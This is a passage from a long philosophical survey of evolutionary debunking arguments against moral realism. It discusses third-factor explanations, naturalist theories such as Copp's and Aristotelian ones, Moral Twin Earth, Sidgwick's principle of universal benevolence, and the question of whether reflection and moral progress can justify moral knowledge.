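Koon gives the debunker's best answer to Vavova, which rests on an *independence requirement*. When people have evidence that one of their faculties may be unreliable, they must not rely on that faculty to decide whether to trust it. Suppose a colleague tells Alex that she has put a drug in his coffee, and that it makes half the people who take it see geese that aren't there. On the way home he sees three geese in a field. He reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because there really are three geese in front of him. This is clearly bad reasoning, even if the drug had no effect on him.

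Koon thinks that when the realist uses her sense that survival is good to show that her moral sense is reliable, she reasons like Alex. According to Koon, this does not lead to general scepticism, because the requirement applies only when the independent evidence, on balance, suggests that a faculty is unreliable. We have no such evidence about the senses, which selection favoured for their accuracy.

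Vavova argues that we can't show that there is such evidence about the moral sense without moral premises, but another case, from Koon, suggests that we can. A physicist gives Pete a clicking box and tells him that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then learns that the manufacturer built the box as a metronome and threw it out because it didn't keep time. He should now doubt that it detects these fields, although he has no idea what they are. Things that evolved or were built for one job are usually bad at most others. The heart, for example, is good at pumping blood but useless for arithmetic. So if selection shaped our moral sense to make us cooperate, we should doubt that it also detects independent moral truths.

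This is a good reply to the claim that we must know something about a subject before we can have evidence that we are wrong about it, but its force depends on how little we know about morality. If Pete knew that morphic resonance had something to do with regular beats, he would be less worried to discover that he had a working metronome. Most people would say they know morality has something to do with how we treat one another, which is also what cooperation is about. Koon replies that we believe this only because of our moral sense. A realist may say instead that it is part of what the word "moral" means, in which case a debunker who sets it aside is no longer talking about morality.

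Koon admits that the independence requirement is the least secure part of the argument. He attributes to the philosopher Thomas Kelly the rival view that people should weigh evidence of their own unreliability together with all their other evidence, including the evidence they started with. A realist could then count the obvious badness of pain in her favour. But even on Kelly's view, evidence of unreliability can outweigh the original evidence, and it presumably should in Alex's case.

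The realist might hope to prevent the doubt from arising. If Alex had known beforehand that he was immune to the drug, his colleague's warning would not have given him a reason to distrust his eyes. The philosopher Andrew Moon has argued that third-factor explanations can be valid replies to debunking arguments under certain conditions. Klenk (2017) disputes this in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*. The difficulty is that the realist's belief that survival is good does seem to come from her moral sense, whereas Alex's knowledge of his immunity would not come from seeing geese.

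Part of the dispute arises because a third-factor explanation could serve two different purposes. One is to explain how moral beliefs could be reliable if moral facts cause nothing. An engineer explaining why a thermometer is accurate has to make claims about temperature, and nobody accuses her of circular reasoning. A realist may likewise make claims about what is good when explaining why moral beliefs are reliable. She can then answer the objection that the match between moral beliefs and moral facts would have to be inexplicable.

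Third-factor explanations do badly at the other job, which is to restore trust in moral beliefs once somebody has a serious reason to doubt them. Survival would seem good to almost any creatures that evolved by natural selection and thought about morality. The people in the paperclip world would find Enoch's explanation as convincing as we do, although its premise would be false there. If people would reach the same reassuring conclusion whether or not their moral beliefs were reliable, reaching it is little evidence that those beliefs are reliable.

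### How much morality survival can explain

Critics of Enoch also object that survival is only one value, and that there may be others that selection never led us to notice. If plants mattered more than people, for instance, we would be doing terrible harm by clearing fields. The possibility of unknown values does not show that we know nothing about morality, just as the possibility of undiscovered planets does not show that we know nothing about Mars. But it does limit what Enoch's explanation can support, because to know that an act is right overall, people need some reason to think they have not missed anything important that counts against it.

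A less successful objection is that Enoch's explanation leads to a harsh form of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Suppose a sadist will kill you unless you torture a dozen very old people, who would survive. You are young and might have children, so torturing them would do more for human survival and reproduction than refusing. Enoch's critics argue that he would have to approve of the torture. They say that, on his account, moral beliefs are trustworthy only because they promote survival, and the belief that you should refuse doesn't promote it.

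This is a misreading of his premise, which is only that survival is at least *somewhat* good. It doesn't follow that nothing else is good, or that people should always do whatever promotes survival, just as money can be somewhat useful without being worth pursuing at any cost. A faculty can also get things right that are unrelated to the purpose it evolved for. Our eyes evolved to help us survive, and they are still reliable when we look at the moon. The objection is still right that survival doesn't explain why the belief that you should refuse is *true*. A realist has to say that people reached that belief by reflecting on simpler ones, and then explain why their reflection can be trusted.

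Tersman raises another difficulty. Even if a realist is allowed to assume a moral premise, she needs to support it with a rich and varied set of moral beliefs. He thinks these beliefs must not be subject to *radical disagreement*, meaning disagreement that would remain even if everyone reasoned well, knew the facts and understood one another. So the success of a third-factor explanation may depend on how much radical moral disagreement there is.

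One reply is that a realist is defending only a consistent set of beliefs, and people who all accept a consistent set can't disagree about what is in it. This seems too easy, because cult members who all accept the same consistent doctrine should still take notice when thoughtful non-members reject it. A better reply is that people agree about a good deal, such as the value of helping kin and returning favours, as the survey of 60 societies suggests. This agreement gives some support to premises about family and cooperation, but not to premises about what people owe to outsiders.

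A more general argument threatens every third-factor explanation. Suppose a person should give up a belief unless she can hold that the fact it concerns helps to explain the belief, or that one thing explains both. Enoch can say that the survival of children helps to explain both why people think it good to feed them and why it *is* good. But this relies on the principle that survival is good, and the fact that people survive does not explain why survival is good. If the principle is basic, nothing else explains it either, so no third factor explains both the principle and anyone's belief in it. The realist should then give up the principle and every belief that depends on it.

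This argument shows that third-factor explanations use a basic principle to connect our beliefs with particular moral facts, but don't explain how we know that principle. Whether the realist must therefore give up the principle depends on whether the demand for an explanatory link is justified. A realist who rejects that demand, perhaps because it also threatens knowledge of mathematics, can keep the principle but still needs another account of how she knows it.

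### More certain than any premise

She might reply that she can be sure the debunker is wrong without such an account. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered sceptics about the external world by saying that he was more certain he had hands than he was of any premise in their arguments. Koon discusses a version of this reply by Jonathan Fuqua. Fuqua says that "nearly every sane person would believe", on considering it, that torturing small children is wrong whatever anyone believes about it. The debunker's premises are at best fairly plausible, so it is more reasonable to think that one of them is false, even if we can't tell which.

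This reply has force. Koon's own debunking argument has four premises. Someone who thinks they are independent and each 90% likely should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. If she is also 99% confident that realism is true and that her belief about torture is justified, she has to change her mind about something, because the premises together imply that these can't both be true. Fuqua advises her to lower her confidence in the premises.

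Koon answers that certainty doesn't protect a belief when the reliability of the faculty behind it is in question. Alex may be completely certain that he sees geese. Koon also describes eight-year-old Jane, who believes that creatures lurk in her house whenever it creaks at night. Her mother tells her that children evolved to fear noises in the dark because those who went to investigate sometimes met leopards. According to Koon, Jane should now stop trusting her belief, however vivid it is.

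These cases differ from the moral one in a way that helps the realist, because Alex has ordinary evidence about a drug and Jane could turn on the light. The argument against moral knowledge also depends on a general principle about when people should distrust their faculties, and philosophers have often had to revise such principles because they led to absurd results. People can reasonably be more confident that torturing children is wrong than that the independence requirement has no exceptions.

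But not all of that certainty supports realism. Street can also say that torturing children is wrong, because she denies only that it would be wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes. Few people have thought about that further claim for long, and it is harder to be 99% sure of it. The Moorean reply therefore defends the belief that torture is wrong better than it defends the realist's account of what makes that belief true.

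It also doesn't explain how anyone knows that torture is wrong. People could be sure that a fast runner would overtake a slow one long before mathematicians had a good account of infinite sums. They were right to reject Zeno's conclusion that this was impossible, but they didn't yet know what was wrong with his argument.

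## If moral facts are natural facts

Realists could explain moral knowledge more directly if moral facts had effects, as ethical naturalists think they do. Poisonous mushrooms kill people, which helps explain why people believe they are poisonous. Similarly, wrong acts might do the sort of harm that turns people against them, and their wrongness would then help explain why people believe they are wrong.

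Naturalists have to say which natural property wrongness is. G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that no such answer could be correct. If being good were the same as being pleasant, he thought, asking whether pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether pleasure is pleasant, and it clearly isn't. *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* (Copp 2012) replies that heat is the average energy of moving molecules, although nobody could have learned this by thinking about the word "heat". *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism* (Williamson 2021) points out that someone can learn the words "furze" and "gorse" at different times of year without realising that they name the same plant. A moral word and a non-moral word might likewise refer to the same property without our noticing.

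### A code that serves society

Copp's own proposal starts from what he calls the problem of sociality. People need to live in societies, but quarrels and conflicts of interest threaten to make them fail. Shared moral codes can reduce this problem, some more than others. Copp holds, roughly, that an act is wrong if the code that would do most to reduce the problem forbids it. On this view, a whole society can be mistaken about right and wrong, because it may not have adopted that code.

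Suppose that each family in a village could grow ten sacks of grain a year, but theft is so common that everyone spends time on guard and grows only seven. In the next village, people believe that stealing is wrong, so few of them steal, nobody stands guard and each family grows ten sacks. More of them survive bad winters, and their neighbours start to copy them. The belief spreads because a rule against stealing meets the village's needs. According to Copp, stealing is wrong for the same reason, so the fact that makes the belief true also helps to explain why people hold it.

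Beliefs about property also seem to change with people's needs. Many hunter-gatherers expect a hunter who kills a large animal to share it with whoever asks. The meat would rot before one family could eat it, and next week the same hunter may come home with nothing. A rule that let him keep it all would serve the group badly, and these groups do not treat asking for a share as theft.

But the code that spreads may suit influential people without being the best one for everybody who lives under it. Copp's account therefore gives us more reason to trust beliefs about theft and murder within a group than beliefs about rank or obedience, since hardly any society could do without rules against such acts.

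How a society treats outsiders is a harder problem. Raiding a weaker tribe might meet a society's needs very well. If only that society's needs count, Copp may have to say the raid is permissible. If everyone's needs count, there is less reason to expect that competition between societies would lead people to the right code.

Street does not think her dilemma refutes this view. A forum comment by Angra Mainyu quotes her reply to Copp, where she concludes that his theory is not realist in the sense the dilemma targets. Copp's theory may not give realists all they want, because it separates moral reasons from practical ones. Moral reasons come from the best code, while practical reasons come from a norm of governing one's life by one's own values. A man who cares only about money might therefore have a decisive moral reason to return a lost wallet and a decisive practical reason to keep it.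 Many realists hoped that moral facts would determine what he should do.

### Flourishing as a human being

An older form of ethical naturalism comes from Aristotle, who thought that to be good is to do well as the kind of thing one is. A good eye sees well, and a good human being lives a good human life. Gel (2026), in *Objectively Wrong!*, defends this view as a way for atheists to keep objective morality. Gel argues that humans have a nature directed towards certain ends, and that acts are good if they help to fulfil it. Murder is contrary to human flourishing, and everyone wants to flourish, so nobody ought to commit murder. Gel accepts that this makes duties depend on a desire, but holds that nobody can lack that desire, so nobody can escape a duty by denying that they have it.

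If moral facts are natural facts, people could learn about morality much as they learn about health. They can see that friendless people tend to be miserable and that children do badly without care. Natural selection might also have helped by inclining people towards many of the things they need.

Gel considers the objection that other species would have evolved different moralities. Besides Darwin's bees and Linville's wolves, he imagines intelligent frogs who abandon their young without remorse.

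Gel's simpler answer is that moral truths differ between species, as truths about diet do. On this view, the truth is only that *human* parents ought to care for their children, and the frogs would be right to think they have no such duty. It would not be luck that each species' morality suited it, because the same history would have produced both its nature and its inclinations. Gel admits that the consequences are disturbing, and quotes the philosopher Edward Feser's suggestion that God could perhaps make creatures for whom torturing babies for fun would be good.

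His other answer is that becoming rational changes what is good for a creature. An intelligent mother bee might feel an urge to kill her daughter but recognise that all rational creatures have a dignity that forbids it. She would then treat the urge as left over from her ancestors and try to control it. This answer is easier to accept, but as Gel says, naturalists would have to explain how such dignity fits into nature and why creatures evolved who could detect it. That is close to the problem ethical naturalism was supposed to solve.

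The first answer also works better for frogs than for humans. An Aristotelian will want to say that a chieftain who raids his neighbours, carries off their daughters and dies contented at eighty with fifty children has failed as a human being. Gel can say so because he thinks that human nature has real ends, but someone who denies that nature has built-in purposes cannot accept this as it stands. She could treat the ends as biological functions, like the heart's function of pumping blood. But selection produced those functions because they helped our ancestors to reproduce, and by that standard the chieftain did very well. If she says that he lacked something more important, she seems to rely on her moral intuitions about what a good life is.

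### Would the belief have been just as useful if it were false?

Opponents of naturalism have a reply to both theories. Suppose Copp is mistaken about what wrongness is, and stealing is right even though the best code forbids it. Believing that stealing is wrong would still have protected just as much grain. They conclude that even if Copp's theory is true, selection favoured the belief because it was useful, and the belief only happens to be true.

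A naturalist may answer that if wrongness is the property of being forbidden by the best code, it could not have been any other property. The opponents reply that they mean epistemic possibility. For all we know before we rely on our moral intuitions, wrongness might be some other natural property, and the story about the grain would be the same.

The same reasoning would imply, strangely, that our ancestors found water by luck. If water turned out not to be H2O, but rivers were still full of H2O, the belief that there is water in the river would be false, yet it would have saved just as many people from thirst. But our ancestors recognised water by sight and taste and knew where to look for it long before anyone knew its chemical composition. A naturalist can say that people similarly knew stealing was wrong long before anyone had a theory of wrongness.

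The comparison helps the naturalist less in choosing between moral theories. When chemists split water, they get two volumes of hydrogen for every one of oxygen, and they would get a different ratio if water had a different composition. It is hard to think of a similar experiment on wrongness. Someone who thinks that wrong acts are those that fail to maximise happiness can agree with Copp about how much grain people steal, who goes hungry and which villages prosper. To decide between the theories, philosophers usually consider cases where the theories imply different verdicts, such as framing an innocent man to calm a mob, and ask which verdict seems right. This method relies on the intuitions whose reliability is in dispute.

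The supposition about water also sounds odd because people used the word "water" for the stuff in rivers, so it is hard to see how that stuff could turn out not to be water. If "wrong" got its meaning in a similar way, from acts such as theft and murder, it would be equally hard to see how most of those acts could turn out to be right.

### Boats, cars and left-handed slaves

*Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on a philosophy blog, describes a theory on which "right" refers to whichever natural property causally regulates our practices of praising and blaming. If people mostly praise acts because they promote happiness, then "right" refers to the property of promoting happiness. Crummett and Swenson explain how this could remove the mystery about moral knowledge. If people had held very different moral beliefs, their moral words would have referred to different properties, and most of their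 beliefs would still have been true.

Many words seem to work like this. Crummett and Swenson imagine crash-landing on a planet whose inhabitants speak a language very like English but call the boats on a lake "cars". In their language, "car" means what "boat" means in ours, and most of what they say about "cars" is true. This doesn't make facts about boats relative, since flying a boat to Earth would not turn it into a car.

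On a second planet, the aliens talk about right and wrong much as we do, except that they say it is right to enslave left-handed people for even a tiny benefit to everyone else. If "right" worked like "car", this would be true in their language, and we would not be disagreeing with them when we called such slavery wrong. Crummett and Swenson think we clearly would be disagreeing, and that the aliens are badly mistaken. So a community's use of moral words does not guarantee that its moral beliefs are accurate.

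This example refutes the simplest version of the theory, on which "right" refers to whatever people call right. It is less effective against a version on which the whole pattern of use determines what the word refers to. A prospector who calls a lump of iron pyrites "gold" is still talking about gold, because he and other speakers mostly apply the word to gold. The aliens agree with us about nearly everything except left-handed people, so their word might refer to the same property as ours, and they might be wrong about whether slavery has it.

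Crummett and Swenson adapted the example from a harder case. In *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*, Horgan and Timmons defend the intuitions behind that case against an attempt to debunk them. Suppose that happiness regulates all our moral talk. On Moral Twin Earth, a planet otherwise very like ours, moral talk is regulated by Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. We say that it is right to kill one person to save five, and the Twin Earthlings say that it is not. According to the theory, each side is telling the truth about a different property. Yet we seem to disagree about a single question, whether to kill the one.

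### How naturalists answer

One reply is that the two communities would agree if they reflected long enough. *Moral Twin Earth* objects that there are many consistent moral views, and that the views people reach by reflection may depend on the ones they start with. A naturalist could say that only people who start with the right values count, but then she has to say which values those are.

In *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, Geirsson argues that people can have a genuine moral disagreement even if their words refer to different things. This is plausible, since we would try to free the left-handed slaves and the aliens would try to stop us. But most realists want to say that the aliens are mistaken about what is right, and they cannot say this if both sides are speaking truly.

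Väyrynen (2018), in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, defends Richard Boyd's theory, the original target of the Moral Twin Earth objection. On Boyd's theory, a word refers to a property only if the property influences the word's use in a way that tends to make what people say about the property more accurate over time. Väyrynen argues that this condition protects the theory from the objection. The condition also makes the theory less useful for explaining moral knowledge, because a naturalist needs a reason to think that our moral talk has been getting more accurate.

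Other naturalists say that both communities refer to the same property because it is an especially natural one. In *Naturalistic Moral Realism, Rationalism, and Non-Fundamental Epistemology*, McPherson (2016) says that the distinction between electrons and protons is part of the structure of the world, while the line between martinis and other cocktails reflects human tastes or historical accident. The philosopher David Lewis proposed that words attach more easily to properties like being an electron, which McPherson calls "elite". If wrongness is elite, then "wrong" could refer to it on both planets, despite the differences in use. The two communities would then really disagree, and at least one would be mistaken.

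Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, explains the shared reference differently. Roughly, we should interpret people in the way that makes their thoughts and actions most reasonable. If a community uses a word to decide whom to blame, the best interpretation will take the word to refer to something it is reasonable to blame people for. But this explanation relies on assumptions about what is reasonable, and a debunker will ask how we know they are true.

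Shared reference makes it harder to explain moral knowledge through language. On the original theory, people would be mostly right because their own use of moral words settled what those words referred to. But if a property's eliteness can make a word refer to it even when people badly misuse that word, both we and the aliens could be wrong about a great deal.

McPherson argues that we can still have moral knowledge. Scientists discover elite properties even though they depend on inferences that observation alone cannot justify, such as the inference from past to future. So moral inquiry need not fail just because it relies heavily on armchair reasoning. Some moral questions are also easier than others. Almost any plausible combination of moral theory and ordinary facts implies that torturing an innocent child is wrong, so people can know this without knowing which theory is correct. McPherson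 acknowledges the complaint that this shows that moral knowledge is possible but doesn't explain how we get it. A debunker would add that we have used our moral intuitions to decide which theories are plausible.

It is also unclear why an elite property should matter so much. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, repeats an example from Matti Eklund in which two communities use "tasty" for different foods. One community happens to like foods that contain a particular chemical element, so its word picks out the more elite property, but nobody would conclude that this community has better taste in food.

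Clarke-Doane thinks there is a deeper problem, which would remain even if everyone's moral words referred to the same thing. A visitor to Moral Twin Earth might know exactly which acts have the property we call "right" and which have the property its inhabitants call "right". If she has to decide whether to kill one person to save five, and the two properties favour different choices, telling her that she *ought* to do what is right doesn't help, because the inhabitants have their own version of "ought", which favours the opposite choice. Clarke-Doane thinks this is a difficulty for any theory, naturalist or not, on which claims about what we ought to do state facts. If he is right, a naturalist might explain how she knows which acts are wrong, but the visitor would still have to decide what to do.

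## Moral knowledge through reason and reflection

Non-naturalists think moral facts have no effects, so they cannot explain moral knowledge by such effects. Many appeal to general reasoning instead. Knowing that there are infinitely many prime numbers would have given early humans no advantage, yet people later proved it with abilities that had probably helped their ancestors plan hunts and catch cheats. Perhaps people discovered in much the same way that slavery is wrong.

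Derek Parfit defended a view of this kind. As Shafer-Landau notes in *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (2012), Parfit pointed out that a belief may have helped our ancestors even if that is not why we hold it. According to Kahane's *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014), Parfit also seems to have thought that people can recognise by reasoning that pain is bad, even if evolution had already pushed them towards that belief.

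Suppose a girl's teachers drill her in Pythagoras's theorem until it seems obvious, and years later she works through a proof. She then knows the theorem, however she first came to believe it. It is difficult to say what would correspond to that proof for the belief that pain is bad. Someone who thinks hard about pain may find only that it still seems bad, and evolution would have made it seem bad to her anyway.

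### Beliefs with no obvious use

A realist might therefore look for moral beliefs that natural selection would not have favoured. Shafer-Landau observes that debunkers attribute a belief to evolution mainly because it would have helped people survive and reproduce. By the same standard, beliefs that would not have helped them do so probably come from somewhere else. His examples include concern for future generations, kindness to small animals and compassion for vulnerable strangers. If people have good reason to trust these beliefs, they can use them to check their other moral beliefs.

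Debunkers can reply that such beliefs are side effects of useful tendencies. Parents who felt sympathy for a crying baby took better care of their own children, and the same sympathy may extend to a stranger's baby or a puppy. Shafer-Landau allows that some such explanations may be right, but thinks debunkers need one for every well-supported belief that seems to have had no use. That overstates the task, since a single broad tendency such as sympathy could explain many of these beliefs.

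McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, doubts that finding intuitions that selection did not shape would help a realist. Eyes are accurate because selection favoured animals that saw well. A moral intuition shaped by neither genetic nor cultural selection would lack this usual explanation of accuracy, so there would be even less reason to expect it to be right. Reasoning might avoid this problem, because selection plausibly did favour accurate reasoning, and people can apply it to questions their ancestors never considered. But reasoning would have to reach some moral conclusions without using evolved intuitions as premises.

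Michael Huemer proposes to start from abstract principles that evolution is unlikely to have distorted. One is that if one thing is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then the first is better than the third. Another is that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. Shafer-Landau objects that such principles are too formal to support any particular view of what is right. Someone who cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe could accept both. The principles can show that a person's moral beliefs conflict, but not which belief she should give up.

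### Equal concern for everyone

Henry Sidgwick offered a principle with more content, which de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (2012). This principle of *universal benevolence* is roughly that each of us must give anyone else's good as much weight as our own, unless their good is smaller or we are less able to know it or bring it about. Sidgwick derived it from two claims he found self-evident. One is that no individual's good matters more than another's from the point of view of the universe. The other is that a rational being should aim at what is good in general, not merely at a part of it.

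Selection would not directly favour people who lived by universal benevolence. Suppose a mother has a loaf of bread that would benefit her own child, but would benefit a stranger's child slightly more. Under this principle, she should give it to the stranger's child, who is unlikely to carry copies of her genes or repay her. De Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people accept the principle because they can reason. Davies (2015) explains that the two compare it with Fermat's last theorem, which was never useful for survival either. Street had asked why an ability that evolved for other purposes should happen to find moral truths. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that a general ability to reason is more likely to evolve than one that works only on useful questions, so people can be expected to discover some truths that are of no use to them.

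They don't trust everything that seems self-evident. According to Davies, they ask whether a claim still seems self-evident after careful reflection, whether other careful thinkers have independently agreed, and whether the intuition has a plausible explanation unrelated to its truth. They think universal benevolence passes these tests but many common moral beliefs fail, including the belief that incest between consenting adult siblings is wrong.

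Kahane objects that universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. The obvious candidates, that pleasure is good for people and pain is bad for them, are among the easiest beliefs to explain by natural selection, since animals that enjoyed being injured would leave few descendants. If such an explanation discredits a belief, people have to give up the belief that pain is bad, and the views of the good life that survive may be very strange, such as Kahane's example of celibate communion with God. If people may instead keep the belief about pain because it survives reflection, many parents will defend their belief that they owe more to their own children in the same way.

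In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, Bramble (2017) defends the belief that pain is bad by reversing the usual evolutionary story. He suggests that animals hated pain from the start, perhaps because even simple creatures could tell that it was bad, and that selection then favoured those whose injuries happened to be painful. Most people assume instead that injuries already hurt and that animals evolved to hate the feeling. Bramble admits that the feeling and the hatred might have evolved together, but he thinks evolution could then have paired the hatred with almost any feeling, whereas pain seems to deserve it. This is weak evidence, because creatures that had evolved to hate a feeling would probably also think it deserved to be hated. Bramble's story also raises a problem for non-naturalists, who usually deny that badness has effects, because it implies that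 the badness of pain may have made animals hate it.

Davies finds a gap earlier in the argument. From the point of view of the universe, one person's good might matter no more than another's because neither matters at all. Sidgwick's claim that they matter equally would then be true, but it would give nobody a reason to help a stranger.

The lack of an evolutionary explanation may not favour benevolence anyway. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which discusses de Lazari-Radek and Singer's article of the same title, Crisp (2025) points out that pure egoism is just as hard to explain. Selection favours people who care about themselves *and* their relatives, so we wouldn't expect it to produce people who think they have reason to pursue only their own good, any more than people who care equally about everybody. Crisp also doubts that careful thinkers have converged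 on universal benevolence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer cite Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism, but these traditions mostly teach people to fulfil their roles and return good treatment, which falls well short of strict impartiality.

Other critics think that the belief in benevolence is open to debunking too. Andes (2019) argues for this in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, and a chapter of Cofnas's thesis, *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* (2020), describes how a debunking explanation could go. One possible explanation is that a preacher who teaches that everyone counts equally can win converts in other tribes more easily than one who teaches that only his own tribe counts. The impartial belief could therefore spread between people even if it did nothing to help them have children. De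 Lazari-Radek and Singer's case then depends heavily on whether people can see directly that the principle is true.

### Seeming and perceiving

Cutter distinguishes two meanings of "just seeing" a truth. The first is an *intellectual seeming*, in which a claim strikes someone as true when she thinks about it, though it may be false. For example, it seems obvious that the volume of a whole must equal the sum of the volumes of its separate parts, but a ball with a volume of one cubic metre can consist entirely of points that each have no volume. The second is an *intellectual perception*, which cannot be mistaken. People can think they see a cat that isn't there, but they can't actually see one. Likewise, nobody could perceive that breaking promises is wrong unless it was wrong.

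The difference matters because of the explanatory disconnect between moral beliefs and moral truths. Suppose breaking promises seems wrong to someone, and she therefore believes that it is. When people believe the false claim about volumes, the seeming alone explains their belief, since there is no fact that could help explain it. Cutter argues that a true seeming presumably produces belief in the same way, so the moral fact plays no part in explaining her belief. If she *perceives* that breaking promises is wrong, however, the fact is part of her perception, and her perception explains her belief. Relying on the seeming alone is like looking at a painting of an invented landscape that happens to match the view outside. She would learn about the view only by looking through the window.

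An atheist who thinks people have intellectual perceptions can therefore supply the explanatory link that Korman and Locke demand. One reason to doubt that people have such perceptions is that false intuitions feel just like true ones, which suggests that both are mere seemings. Cutter tentatively accepts that human intuitions are mere seemings.

He also thinks intellectual perception fits awkwardly with naturalism, though it doesn't contradict the claim that nothing concrete exists beyond the natural world. Most naturalists think the mind is wholly physical, and it is hard to understand how a brain could be in contact with a fact that has no location and causes nothing. When someone sees a cat, light travels from the cat to her eye, but nothing travels to her from the wrongness of breaking a promise.

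A naturalist could give up the idea that the mind is wholly physical. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed that basic laws link physical brain states to conscious experiences, and a naturalist could add a law by which sufficiently complex brains also perceive abstract truths. Cutter replies that it would be odd for a universe with no purpose to have a basic law that gives its inhabitants such knowledge. He reports that the philosopher Tomas Bogardus grants that naturalists can accept such a power but calls it "incongruous" with their view.

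An incongruous belief can still be true. A naturalist who already thinks people perceive mathematical truths might not need a separate law for moral ones. But she would still have to explain why people so often fail to perceive moral truths, even when they reason as well as Aristotle, who defended slavery.

### Whether reflection can correct its starting points

The philosopher William FitzPatrick gives reflection a larger role. According to McKay, he thinks that evolution supplied only the raw abilities, and that people can train themselves to recognise why acts are wrong. In his example, people who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls point out that it is cruel and demeaning and arbitrarily deprives girls of important opportunities. FitzPatrick holds that these features do make it wrong, that competent people recognise this, and that the wrongness therefore helps explain their belief.

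McKay asks how people came to think that cruelty and arbitrariness count against a practice. If they worked it out by reflection, they must have started from some other idea of what makes acts wrong. At some point they must have relied on intuitions, which evolution and culture shaped. McKay compares people who reflect on such intuitions to a scientist whose incompetent assistants have given him inaccurate data. Thinking carefully about the data will not make them accurate.

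FitzPatrick objects that this assumes our moral beliefs are worthless, which is what the debunker is supposed to prove. McKay answers that he assumes only that the *starting points* are probably misleading, and that the evolutionary argument supports this assumption. The answer is fair, but it means McKay's objection about reflection adds to the earlier debunking arguments and cannot replace them.

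Jeremy Bentham's reflections on homosexuality provide a test of whether reason can lead to moral knowledge. In the 1780s, English courts could hang men for having sex with each other, and hardly anyone in public life objected. Bentham wrote about such acts in the language of disgust usual at the time. But in an essay he never published, he also wrote that he had searched for years for a good enough reason to punish them so severely, and had found none. The acts harmed nobody, and the punishments caused terrible suffering. Most people in Britain now agree with the essay's conclusion.

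McKay is right that Bentham relied on an intuition, that suffering is bad, to reason his way out of disgust. But Bentham's reflection did more than pass on the faults of the intuitions he began with. When his disgust conflicted with his intuition about suffering, he rejected the disgust, which had nothing to support it except the feeling itself.

Reflection can expose moral errors that make people's intuitions conflict, but not errors that all those intuitions share. A surveyor who measures the angles of a flat triangular field as 61, 60 and 62 degrees knows she has made a mistake, because they should add up to 180. But if her tape measure has stretched, every length will be wrong in the same proportion and her map will still look consistent. Evolved intuitions do conflict, as when someone feels both sympathy for a stranger and suspicion of him, so people can find some of their mistakes.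 But if *all* their intuitions favoured beings that can suffer over something else that mattered more, comparing those intuitions would not reveal the error.

Crisp gives a more recent example, this time of an intuition that we would expect selection to favour. He used to think it just as rational to give special weight to one's own good as to promote everyone's. He then imagined visiting two planets, one whose inhabitants throw away good things for no reason and one whose inhabitants are entirely unselfish. The unselfish ones seemed to him less open to criticism, and he now doubts that self-interest has the standing he once gave it. So reflection can weaken even an intuition that was useful to our ancestors, though again only by setting it against another intuition.

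Some realists hope to avoid relying on intuitions of this sort. Shafer-Landau and Terence Cuneo argue that "cruelty is wrong" is true because of the concepts it contains, so anyone who fully understands them can know it. McKay replies that you can learn from the concept of a mermaid that any mermaid has a tail, but not that there are any mermaids. If being wrong is part of what "cruelty" means, then calling the burning of a cat cruel is already a moral judgement. If "cruelty" just means causing pain for fun, everyone can agree that the children are cruel, but it is much less clear that the wrongness of what they do follows from the meaning of the word.

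### The spread of liberal values

If reflection does bring people closer to moral truth, one might expect different societies to move in the same direction. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer argues that they have. Over the centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and judicial torture, given women the vote, become democracies and come to see less glory in war. The values behind these changes, which Huemer calls liberal in a broad sense, are moral equality, respect for individual dignity and opposition to needless violence. The changes have been too fast for genetic evolution to explain. He thinks the best explanation is that these values are correct and that people have gradually recognised this.

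In Huemer's account, moral progress begins with people who are slightly less biased than their neighbours and notice that an accepted practice is wrong. They can persuade others to make a modest change, though not to abandon everything they believe. The next generation grows up with the improved view, and its own reformers start from there. Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if unrelated forces had made slavery less popular, women's suffrage more popular and torture less acceptable, all in line with one coherent set of values.

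These forces were connected, however. Lucretia Mott and Elizabeth Cady Stanton met in London in 1840 at an anti-slavery convention that refused to let women take part as delegates. Eight years later they helped organise the first women's rights convention in the United States. Countries also copied one another, traded with one another and forced their laws on one another. Business suits have spread to nearly every capital city in the world, but that doesn't show that they are objectively the correct thing to wear.

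*From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* (Arvan, 2021) reports that Cofnas explains the convergence partly by self-interest, which Cofnas thinks does not track moral truth. Arvan argues that this explanation has a gap. Self-interest doesn't explain every case well. Britain gave up a profitable slave trade in 1807 and then paid its navy for decades to suppress other countries' slave trade. But many of the campaigners were Quakers and evangelicals, and their religious convictions explain their persistence at least as well as insight into non-natural facts does.

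In *Contingency, sociality, and moral progress*, Leffler (2024) uses moral progress to argue against non-naturalists. Leffler agrees that there has been progress, but thinks its speed shows how strongly culture and psychology influence moral beliefs. These influences could easily have led people to different beliefs. If they have no connection with non-natural moral facts, people's beliefs are probably wrong. If they do lead people towards those facts, non-naturalists have to explain how, and Leffler expects any such explanation to be worse than an ordinary social one. For example, if trade makes nations think better of each other, we can predict that they will fight less as trade grows, whereas Huemer's theory gives us no way to predict when or where somebody will notice a moral truth.

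Leffler also thinks this argument avoids the usual third-factor replies. Humans share one evolutionary history, so a single value such as survival might link what selection favoured with what is good. But culture can lead people to believe almost anything, so it is much harder to find one value that would link all the beliefs it produces with moral truth.

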